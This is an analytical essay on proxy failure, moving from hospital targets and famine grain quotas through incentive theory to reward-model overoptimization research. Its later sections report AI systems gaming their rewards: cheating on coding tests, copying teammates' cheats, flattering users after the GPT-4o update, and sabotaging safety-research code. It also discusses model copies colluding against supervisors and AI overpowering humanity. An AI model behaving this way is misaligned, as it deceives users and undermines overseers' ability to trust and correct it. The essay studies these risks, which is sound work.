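In 2001 the English health service began publishing star ratings for hospitals and other services, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers who did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this "targets and terror".

The reported improvements were large. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for planned hospital treatment. The figure was 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Scotland's real figure may have been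 higher, because its published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients, as *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* notes.

According to official figures, 96 per cent of emergency patients in England left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. The survey figure was still up from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests a real improvement that the official figures exaggerated.

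Some of the tactics behind these figures were harmless or even helpful, such as bringing in extra staff while inspectors measured performance. Others defeated the purpose:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times so that they came in under the eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
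- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much came at the expense of care that the targets didn't cover. Later judgements depend partly on what the true goal was. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, has "no doubt" that the approach worked in England, where waiting times fell sharply and steadily. But *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research showing that hospitals hardly increased their overall activity and met targets partly by treating the longest waiters before more urgent cases. A systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* found that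 the four-hour target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes.

The targets shortened waits, but if the goal was better health, the evidence suggests that shorter waits stopped tracking it, and the eye patients ended up worse off overall. More pressure seemed to improve measured waits further. Australia's version of the four-hour target had very different effects from state to state, which *New Zealand's emergency department target* attributes to how much emphasis each state government placed on it.

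### Grain targets in a famine

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) traces many of the deaths to the way the state collected grain. The government wanted as much as possible for cities, exports and reserves, while leaving farmers enough to keep working. Poor communication, made worse by political tensions, made it hard to respond to each harvest. The government therefore fixed every region's deliveries in advance, using a production target based on past output as a proxy for the actual harvest.

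Suppose, with invented numbers, that two regions have equal populations. Each needs 60 units of grain to keep its people fit for work, or just 25 to keep them alive. The government expects 260 units from the fertile region and 100 from the poor one, so it demands 200 and 40. Both harvests then fall 15 per cent short of what it expected.

| Region | Expected harvest | Demanded | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
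|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | 260 | 200 | 221 | 21 |
| Poor | 100 | 40 | 85 | 45 |

The two regions together have enough food to keep everyone alive, but people starve in the one that grew more. In the data, Meng and colleagues find that rural areas that produced more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. After deliveries in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to survive. They calculate that the rigid collection system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

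This proxy failure was not a typical case of Goodhart's law. Past output became a bad guide because harvests fell, and no one had been selecting for regions where past output overstated the current harvest. Pressure still made the error deadlier, because the state took a share of the harvest about 28 per cent higher in 1959 than in 1958, which left less margin for a wrong forecast.

False reports of harvests are closer to the usual story. Officials were known to exaggerate grain production during the Great Leap Forward, the industrialization campaign, and the central government, which had an obvious motive to blame someone else, later said local leaders had misled it. Meng and colleagues estimate harvests from weather, land and population data instead of those reports, so their 32 to 43 per cent doesn't measure the effect of exaggeration. They also cite a study by Kung and Chen, which attributes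 about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism that led provinces to hand over more grain. Provincial leaders' career concerns probably contributed to that radicalism, but the figure doesn't isolate their effect.

The famine also had causes that had little to do with proxies. The government moved farm workers into industry, favoured the cities, overcommitted to exports and stopped peasants from migrating. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths had occurred. Badly chosen proxies were therefore one of several causes of the catastrophe, in a country where one authority controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food.

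### Are governments the better comparison?

One critic of Grace's argument points out that the governments of the United States and China are much stronger than any company, so the worst risks should come from governments. Governments do have a more alarming record than companies. They have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions of people. Companies may look safe partly because stronger governments restrain them. No major government, for example, would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons.

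The critic thinks it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the case for AI risk overall, since no government has ever ruled everyone and none seems to last forever. But that record does make the corporate record less reassuring. According to Meng and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in non-market economies, including China, the Soviet Union and North Korea.

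A government can be dangerous without having a bad proxy. Two states could each know exactly what they want and still fight a nuclear war because they fear each other or want the same territory. The history of governments is therefore stronger evidence that power is dangerous than that proxies are. A critic who blames a disaster on proxies has to show that a measure led people away from their goal, as Meng and colleagues do for part of the famine.

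### Constant pressure, partial failure

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give a general account of both the successes and the failures. The title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear in the city and, as in the cobra story, some people bred more rats.

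They argue that pressure on a proxy arises when people or things gain or lose by their score on it, and when the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the score that don't serve the goal equally well. Most institutions meet both conditions. But by "proxy failure" they mean any divergence between proxy and goal, and they stress that it is often only partial. The extent of the divergence depends on what counteracts the pressure.

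Grades can inflate and still show which pupils are better. Some animal signals can't be faked because they depend directly on the quality they advertise. A scheme may collapse once it drifts too far, as Hanoi's did. John and colleagues expect a proxy to diverge less from its goal when whoever sets it is under pressure to get results, and more when they face few constraints. That fits the cases of Safelite, which would lose money on bad work, and the Chinese state, which could keep collecting grain while farmers starved.

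The account is hard to test, because whenever a proxy holds up, one can credit some constraint after the fact. John and colleagues say that their claim about complexity still needs rigorous testing. If they are right, the universal objection is correct that almost every proxy comes under pressure, but it doesn't follow that the proxy fails, let alone that it fails badly.

### Evolution and human drives

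John and colleagues also apply their account to the human brain. Natural selection favours traits that lead to surviving offspring, but people mostly act on drives that used to have that effect. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to nutritious food and now encourages overeating. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, and addictive drugs boost it without providing anything of value. Yet most people control such impulses from day to day.

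Both sides in the debate about AI use this example. Pessimists stress that selection for reproduction produced creatures who want other things and use contraception when they can, while optimists point to the roughly eight billion people alive as evidence that human drives still lead to a great many children. Both are right, because they describe different degrees of failure. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries, but the population is still far larger than it was when those drives evolved.

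The example is also less reassuring for designers than for everyone else. People wrong no one by having fewer children than natural selection would favour, because evolution has no interests. But an AI that thrived while pursuing something other than what its designers intended could harm their interests.

### Looking back from a world that survived

People and firms usually pursue proxies without catastrophe, but not always. Proxies often stop tracking their goals when the stakes are high, as in Chicago and in English hospitals. Some also cause net losses, though Safelite shows that an imperfect proxy can still bring large gains. Catastrophes are much rarer, and the famine had many causes besides its targets. This record is enough to reject the argument that using a proxy must end in disaster, but it can't show that proxies would be safe under much stronger optimization than any institution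 has applied.

Extinction is a special case, because nobody would be left to record it. Grace observes that no entity has ever rapidly destroyed the world, and takes this as an initial reason to doubt that AI would. But if a thousand civilizations each had a 1 per cent chance per century of being wiped out by their own organisations, and another thousand had a 50 per cent chance, about 970 of the first group and 125 of the second would remain after three centuries. Historians in all the surviving civilizations would find no extinctions in their past. Philosophers disagree about how much they should infer from their own survival, but the historians couldn't tell from a clean record alone which group they belonged to.

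This problem doesn't affect the evidence on milder failures, since people survive bad schools, bankruptcies and even famines and can record what happened. But that evidence is subject to a weaker kind of selection, because companies tend to drop pay schemes that lose money, and companies that expect piece rates to do harm never adopt them. The proxies in use today are partly those that remained after others failed, so their record probably makes proxies look safer than a newly invented one would be.

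## What keeps proxies in human institutions in check, and would it restrain AI?

Several things limit the damage that proxies do in human institutions. People find only some of the ways to game a measure. Employers keep many incentives weak, use several measures at once and replace measures that go wrong. Courts and competitors punish some abuses, and most workers care at least a little about doing the job properly. A defender of the universal objection can accept all of this but argue that an AI system would escape these restraints, which is more plausible for some restraints than for others.

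### Why a distorted measure calls for a weak incentive

Economists study proxies as part of the principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) sets out a simple model that George Baker used to study what makes a good performance measure.

The worker splits effort between two tasks, a = (a₁, a₂). The work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the employer, but the employer can tie pay only to the measure g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the worker |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The worker gets a salary plus b for each unit of the measure, so b is the strength of the incentive.

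The worker chooses a to maximize b(g·a) − |a|²/2. An extra unit of effort on the first task earns b·g₁ and costs a₁, so the worker stops at a₁ = b·g₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = b·g₂. Pay only moves money from one side to the other, so what the two sides gain together is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort:

S(b) = f·a − |a|²/2 = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

The value grows in proportion to b, but the cost grows with b². The surplus is highest where its slope, f·g − b|g|², is zero:

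b* = f·g / |g|²

Now let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The first task is useful work, and the second is pure gaming, which raises the measure just as much for the same effort but is worth nothing. Then S(b) = b − b².

| Incentive b | Useful effort | Gaming | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

With a perfect measure, the best incentive would be 1 and the surplus 0.5. Half of all effort goes into gaming this imperfect measure, but the employer still does better by using it weakly than by ignoring it. If we count the cost of effort as part of the true goal, the breaking point is an incentive of 0.5, and incentives above 1 produce a net loss.

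Useful work never falls in this example. The loss comes from effort wasted on gaming, which the employer has to pay for because nobody would take the job otherwise. If gaming also does damage, the best incentive is even weaker. It drops to 0.25 when a unit of gaming does half as much harm as a unit of work does good, and to zero when the harm and the good are equal.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in measuring distortion by the angle θ between f and g. With the best incentive, the surplus is cos²θ times what a perfect measure would give, or half as much in the example, where θ is 45 degrees. Correlation is a poor substitute for this angle. A division's earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because of the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings still has a reason to neglect the long term.

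*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, a 2004 working paper on the bonuses of car dealership managers, finds that firms appear to base the main bonus on the best performance measure available, judged by risk, distortion and room for manipulation.

The lesson applies to AI, but the mechanism doesn't automatically. People respond to a smaller bonus by doing less, because effort is a burden to them. A system that picks the option with the highest score has no such burden, and halving every score leaves the same option on top. A weak incentive restrains it only if developers add something that counts against the score, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A badly set incentive also does more harm when effort is easier. If effort is a tenth as burdensome, the best incentive is still 0.5, but setting it at 2 loses 20 instead of 2.

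### When the best bonus is none at all

In Gibbons's version of the model, working harder on one task doesn't make the other harder. In most jobs the tasks compete for time, so a measure that merely leaves something out does more harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. A job done with no care is worthless.

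They prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus at a constant rate, the best sets the bonus at zero. An hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor whether it goes to speed or care, so even a small reward for speed is a reason to move every hour from care to speed. With only a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour either and can divide the time as the homeowner asks. Weakening the incentive rather than removing it is therefore the right rule when the problem is wasteful gaming, but not when the measure draws effort away from something essential.

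Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why fast-food chains gave such different incentives to the people running otherwise similar restaurants. At the time they wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profits. Franchisees own the long-term value of their business, so they have a reason to look after it even when strong incentives push them towards sales. A hired manager with the same incentives might run the restaurant down.

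The fixed wage works because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working, up to a limit, and will go along with the employer's wishes when doing so leaves them no worse off. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) extends this to companies that want both profit and social impact, where impact is harder to measure. Investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do. They can then offer strong profit incentives without distorting the manager's choices, because the manager's bias toward impact offsets the incentives' bias toward profit.

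AI models may have something like this too. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and so picks up many habits of competent work that no reward model has scored. Wang and Huang's model of AI training also allows for an agent that has partly adopted its designer's goal. But paying a worker a bonus leaves their character mostly unchanged, whereas training on a proxy changes the model itself and could erode the habits that made the proxy safe. It is also hard to check what goals a model has learned. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, sees this difficulty as a restraint, since people who can't verify an AI system's values have a reason to give the job to someone else.

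Removing a bonus for good test scores doesn't remove all the pressure to raise them. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores can bring a later pay rise or a better class. A lab that trains only lightly against a benchmark but releases whichever model scores highest on it creates the same kind of pressure.

### How many tricks does the agent know?

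Suppose the worker in the first example knows k ways of gaming the measure instead of one, and each raises the measure as much as real work does for the same effort. The surplus becomes b − (k + 1)b²/2, and the best incentive is 1/(k + 1).

| Tricks known | Best incentive | Surplus at the best incentive | Surplus if b stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
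| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

With the same measure, an incentive of 0.5 is ideal for someone who knows one trick, useless for someone who knows three, and harmful for someone who knows nine. A company could therefore run a bonus scheme successfully for years, then lose money on the same scheme after giving the job to an AI system that searches more widely.

Human ignorance of exploits is probably the restraint least likely to carry over to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law and economics of agency to AI, cites experimental work reporting that more capable agents often earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Still, the best incentive in the table is always above zero, because a weak enough incentive always gains something, although with nine tricks the gain is only a tenth of what a perfect measure would give.

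### Several measures and a boss's judgement

An employer who can measure the gaming separately can subtract it. In the first example, paying for (a₁ + a₂) − a₂ rewards useful work alone, and the incentive can go back up to 1. But every trick needs its own measure, and someone has to know about the trick first.

Many employers add human judgement for this reason. A supervisor can mark someone down for a trick that no formula anticipated. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer well known for its piece rates, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. At Citicorp, part of a currency trader's bonus depended on how well the bank's salespeople thought the trader had handled their clients' orders.

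No court can enforce a promise to judge fairly, so an arrangement that depends on one lasts only while both sides value their reputations. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that better objective measures can strengthen such promises by making the relationship worth more to the firm. But objective measures can also destroy these promises if they are good enough that the firm can break its word and rely on the formula.

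Developers can combine measures in the same way, scoring a model's answers with several reward models and asking people to review a sample. Adding measures helps as long as the system can't find a bad output that scores well on all of them. Judgement is harder to transfer to AI. Workers at Lincoln Electric could flatter a supervisor, but none of them could try a million versions of their behaviour and keep whatever the supervisor liked best. Training against human ratings comes much closer to that kind of search.

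### Repair works for a while

Until 1992, Sears paid its auto mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Some mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the business across the state. Sears abolished the commissions. At Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, salespeople earned commission only if a customer bought a bigger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits over millions of dollars, following charges that its salespeople had deceived customers into buying bigger subscriptions by overstating the customers' past use of the service.

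In both cases people outside the company saw signs of harm, had the power to object, and did so while the company could still change course. AI could make outsiders less likely to notice harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the effort people put into verification determines whether AI really adds to what they can do. It also cites a model in which workers put less effort into finding things out when an AI usually makes the decision. But AI can also help with checking. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that science's drift towards gamed metrics isn't inevitable, because it depends on how much effort verification takes, which AI could change. Lean shows how much easy checking can achieve, but few goals are as easy to check as a proof.

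In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how repair could fail for society as a whole. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals that are not, such as helping them decide whether that candidate would bring about the society they want. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we achieve the two kinds of goal.

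The proxies then stop tracking what people want, one by one. Companies increasingly earn profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel safe by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the system gets more complicated, the repairs become too hard for humans to work out. People hand the repairs to AI systems too, which also pursue something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time.

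This differs from the usual picture of one powerful system ruining the world with one bad proxy. Each proxy may fail only partially, and the damage comes from millions of systems pursuing easily measured goals better than anyone can pursue goals that are hard to measure. This version of the worry most resembles what has happened in schools and hospitals. It requires both imperfect proxies and complexity that grows faster than people can make repairs. In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman doubts that it would stay unclear for long whether people could keep up. He argues that if AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will use them to align others better and undo much of the manipulation, and that if people have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

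### Law, rivals and the power to ignore them

Institutions can use rules where they lack good measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that the harder it is to measure someone's main work, the more an employer should restrict what else they do. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during the day because missed sales already reduce their pay, but an official on a fixed wage has no such penalty and needs rules. Developers can restrict an AI system in the same way, for example by not letting it send money or change its own tests.

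Punishment transfers less easily to AI. A fine deters a company because its managers don't want to lose money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive has no effect on an AI agent unless it enters the agent's decision problem, whatever the designers call it. A court can still fine the developer or owner, who can then change or withdraw the system if they are still able to.

Jenner and Treutlein doubt that the checks on human institutions would restrain AI. Grace argues that the case for AI catastrophe proves too much because it would also apply to corporations. Jenner and Treutlein reply that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation consists of relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and spend much effort on coordination. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to scale much further, and people to keep building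 more capable ones until some could overpower everyone else.

One reader answered that the power needed to do this keeps rising. The conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 Spanish soldiers. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword, but could not take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. The reader argued that people will likewise get better at controlling AI systems and may use some of them to keep others in check. Grace imagines a similar stalemate, in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance and brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

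Jenner and Treutlein accepted that this was an important point and that their reply had not dealt with it well. They still expect AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it, and think a great deal depends on whether people can get trustworthy help from some AI systems in supervising others. The reader thought the main question was whether AI systems would collude. Copies of one model are more alike than a company's employees, which might make it easier for them to work together against their supervisors. Defences that rely on AI systems checking each other are therefore weakest when the systems are most alike.

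Jenner and Treutlein suggested that pursuing proxies harder might still do good for now, but that this could reverse as optimization gets stronger. Such a breaking point is plausible, but neither they nor the reader offered a way to estimate how far away it is.

### Which differences concern optimization strength?

Finding more exploits and wearing down a human judge by trying millions of variations are both forms of stronger optimization. Both make a proxy fail under an incentive that was safe before.

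Jenner and Treutlein emphasize the difference in power. A chess program can search very hard without being able to harm anyone, while a general of ordinary ability can start a war. Power determines whether courts and rivals can stop a system once its proxy has failed, and therefore how bad the failure gets. Speed affects how much time people have to fix the proxy. Sears had time to scrap its commissions, but a system that does ten years' worth of damage in a week might leave no time to react. Shared goals determine how an agent treats what the proxy leaves out. An agent that cares about those things can pursue a flawed measure quite hard without neglecting them.

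Together, these differences can make a strong case against a particular proposal. A fast, powerful system with no concern for what its proxy omits would be dangerous even under moderate optimization. But that case depends on facts about the system and its surroundings, while the universal objection is supposed to hold without them. A critic who treats AI differently from companies only because it optimizes more strongly has to say roughly how many faults the system can find in its proxy and how hard it will push on them. For example, a worker who knows nine tricks produces a gain at an incentive of 0.1 and a loss at 0.5.

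## What happens in trained models as optimization grows stronger?

Researchers can measure how an AI model's performance on the true goal changes as optimization of a proxy gets stronger, because they control how many answers they sample and how long they train. A comparable experiment on a school would require making it pursue its targets, say, ten times harder, which nobody can do.

### A rise and then a fall

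Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, and then optimized a language model against each smaller model. In this set-up, the gold model's score is the true goal and the smaller model's score is the proxy.

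As optimization got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R the gain in gold score over that policy. Two formulas fit the results well:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α is how much gold score the model gains per unit of d at first, and β is how quickly that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues connect both coefficients to types of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the amount by which its slope exceeds α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the model moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall in gold score, because with such error the gold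 score would keep rising forever.

The formulas also give the breaking point, where R peaks, and the point where a net loss begins, where R returns to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the breaking point | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Highest gain in gold score | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where net loss begins | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Nats at net loss, compared with the breaking point | 4 times | 7.4 times |

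Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and does worse than the reference policy only past 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. A developer could easily draw enough answers to pass the peak, but would never draw enough to do worse than the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, so it could make that outcome a practical risk.

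Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles the highest gain and quadruples the number of nats at the breaking point. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

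Gao and colleagues found that the size of the model they optimized made surprisingly little difference. The gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If larger models were better at finding faults in a reward model, the larger one's gold score should have peaked earlier. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's. Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, so the experiments don't measure errors in human judgement.

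### What later work confirmed and revised

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. According to a summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model under these methods.

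Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a reward model learns from M comparisons between answers. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the number of nats the model may move, the average gain in true reward is at most

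σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

This combines two limits. First, moving a model K nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect measure. Second, the comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of those has a reward at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average, and the data contain no information about any other answer. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the second limit is the lower one, and further optimization can't produce any more gain.

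Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by only 40 per cent, and the amount the proxy can usefully be optimized increases by about 6 nats.

Their theory also includes an imperfect proxy that never makes true reward decline. It scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so on average any gain in the proxy is matched by an equal gain in true reward. Under stronger optimization, true reward levels off but doesn't fall, so the only failure is lost tracking. Like the discount for the optimizer's curse, this proxy works only if the designer knows how true rewards are distributed. Ordinary reward models come with no such guarantee.

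Larger reward models aren't always more robust either. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight public reward models pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit common faults in scoring. The models preferred the good answer between 68 and 84 per cent of the time, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. The models differed in training as well as size, so this doesn't contradict the trend Gao and colleagues found among models trained alike, but it does mean that a reward model's size isn't a reliable guide to its robustness.

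Developers can also retrain the reward model during training. If they split the same distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k and a breaking point k times as far away. This assumes each new reward model is as good a guide as the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows over-optimization, but that the gains shrink with each round.

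### Other shapes the curve can take

The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization grows stronger. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-n and similar methods when the true reward is bounded, and distinguish four patterns: the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start. The pattern depends on whether answers get better or worse as the proxy score rises, at both the bottom and the top of its range.

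Suppose each answer is either good or bad, depending on how its proxy score ranks among the model's ordinary answers. The highest-scoring of n answers falls below a given percentile q with probability qⁿ, so we can calculate how often best-of-n returns a good answer.

| Which answers are good | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (improvement) | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
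| Top half, except the top 1% (hacking) | 49% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottom half and the top 1% (grokking) | 51% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Bottom half (immediate decline) | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top half, except the top 1%, plus the top 0.01% | 49% | 90% | 38% | 10% | 100% |

The case in the last row fits none of the four regimes because its curve turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that rules out such a case for any bounded reward, so the theorem can't be right as stated. Their proof relies on a result about fixed functions but applies it to a function that changes with n. The four regimes cover every case where average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

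A lab that tested up to 1,000 draws would see the same pattern in the second and last rows. If it extrapolated from that pattern, it would be wrong about one of them. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a fault that appears only at scores above those its test reaches.

### A small change can land on an exploit

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against distance from the reference policy, but a model that moves further isn't always overrated more. In Wahi's counterexample, a model produces three answers with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the scorer gives the second one a 1, so it overrates the model by 0.33 on average. Moving the model 0.280 nats, mostly towards the first answer, reduces the overrating to 0.15. Moving it only 0.013 nats, towards the second answer, increases the overrating to 0.40.

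In a longer example, the scorer's worst mistake is giving a high score to a worthless answer that the model already produces half the time. Shifting the model towards that answer cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy score reaches 0.87. By the KL formula, this shift is about 0.44 nats, roughly the same as picking the best of three draws. When the scorer's mistakes are on rare answers instead, best-of-n first raises the true reward to 0.68, and the reward falls towards 0.10 only after many more draws.

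Wahi describes a similar case in a production system, where an edit to the instructions made a model adopt the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of the model's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

Distance does limit how much a proxy's error can grow. If all the scorer's errors lie within a range of width M, moving a model by KL nats can widen the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most M√(KL/2). For the move of 0.013 nats, the limit is 0.08, and the actual increase was 0.07. A developer who keeps the distance very small can therefore rule out a large new error, although a critic can't infer from a large distance that a proxy has failed.

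### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas, reinforced people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model anyway.

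Here a proxy made a product with hundreds of millions of users worse, and the usual checks missed it. The decline ended quickly because the flattery was so blatant that users complained at once. A slightly too agreeable model might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### When cheating spreads

In coding tasks, the proxy is whether the model's program passes a set of tests. A model that passes them without solving the problem wastes the developer's time, but that alone isn't dangerous. The bigger concern is that learning to cheat might change how the model behaves in other situations.

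In a 2025 study, Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments from the company's production training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code written for safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

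Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the last as rewriting the training prompts to explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model may still learn to cheat, but it learns cheating as something its instructions allow.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misbehaviour increased when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in models that never learned to do so. Inoculation prompts kept misbehaviour close to the level of this second group. Training a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour did not protect it, even though the model then professed that belief. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

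Cheating can also spread between models without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. One OpenAI model broke the rule 7 per cent of the time working alone. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

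Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied them. Warnings worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

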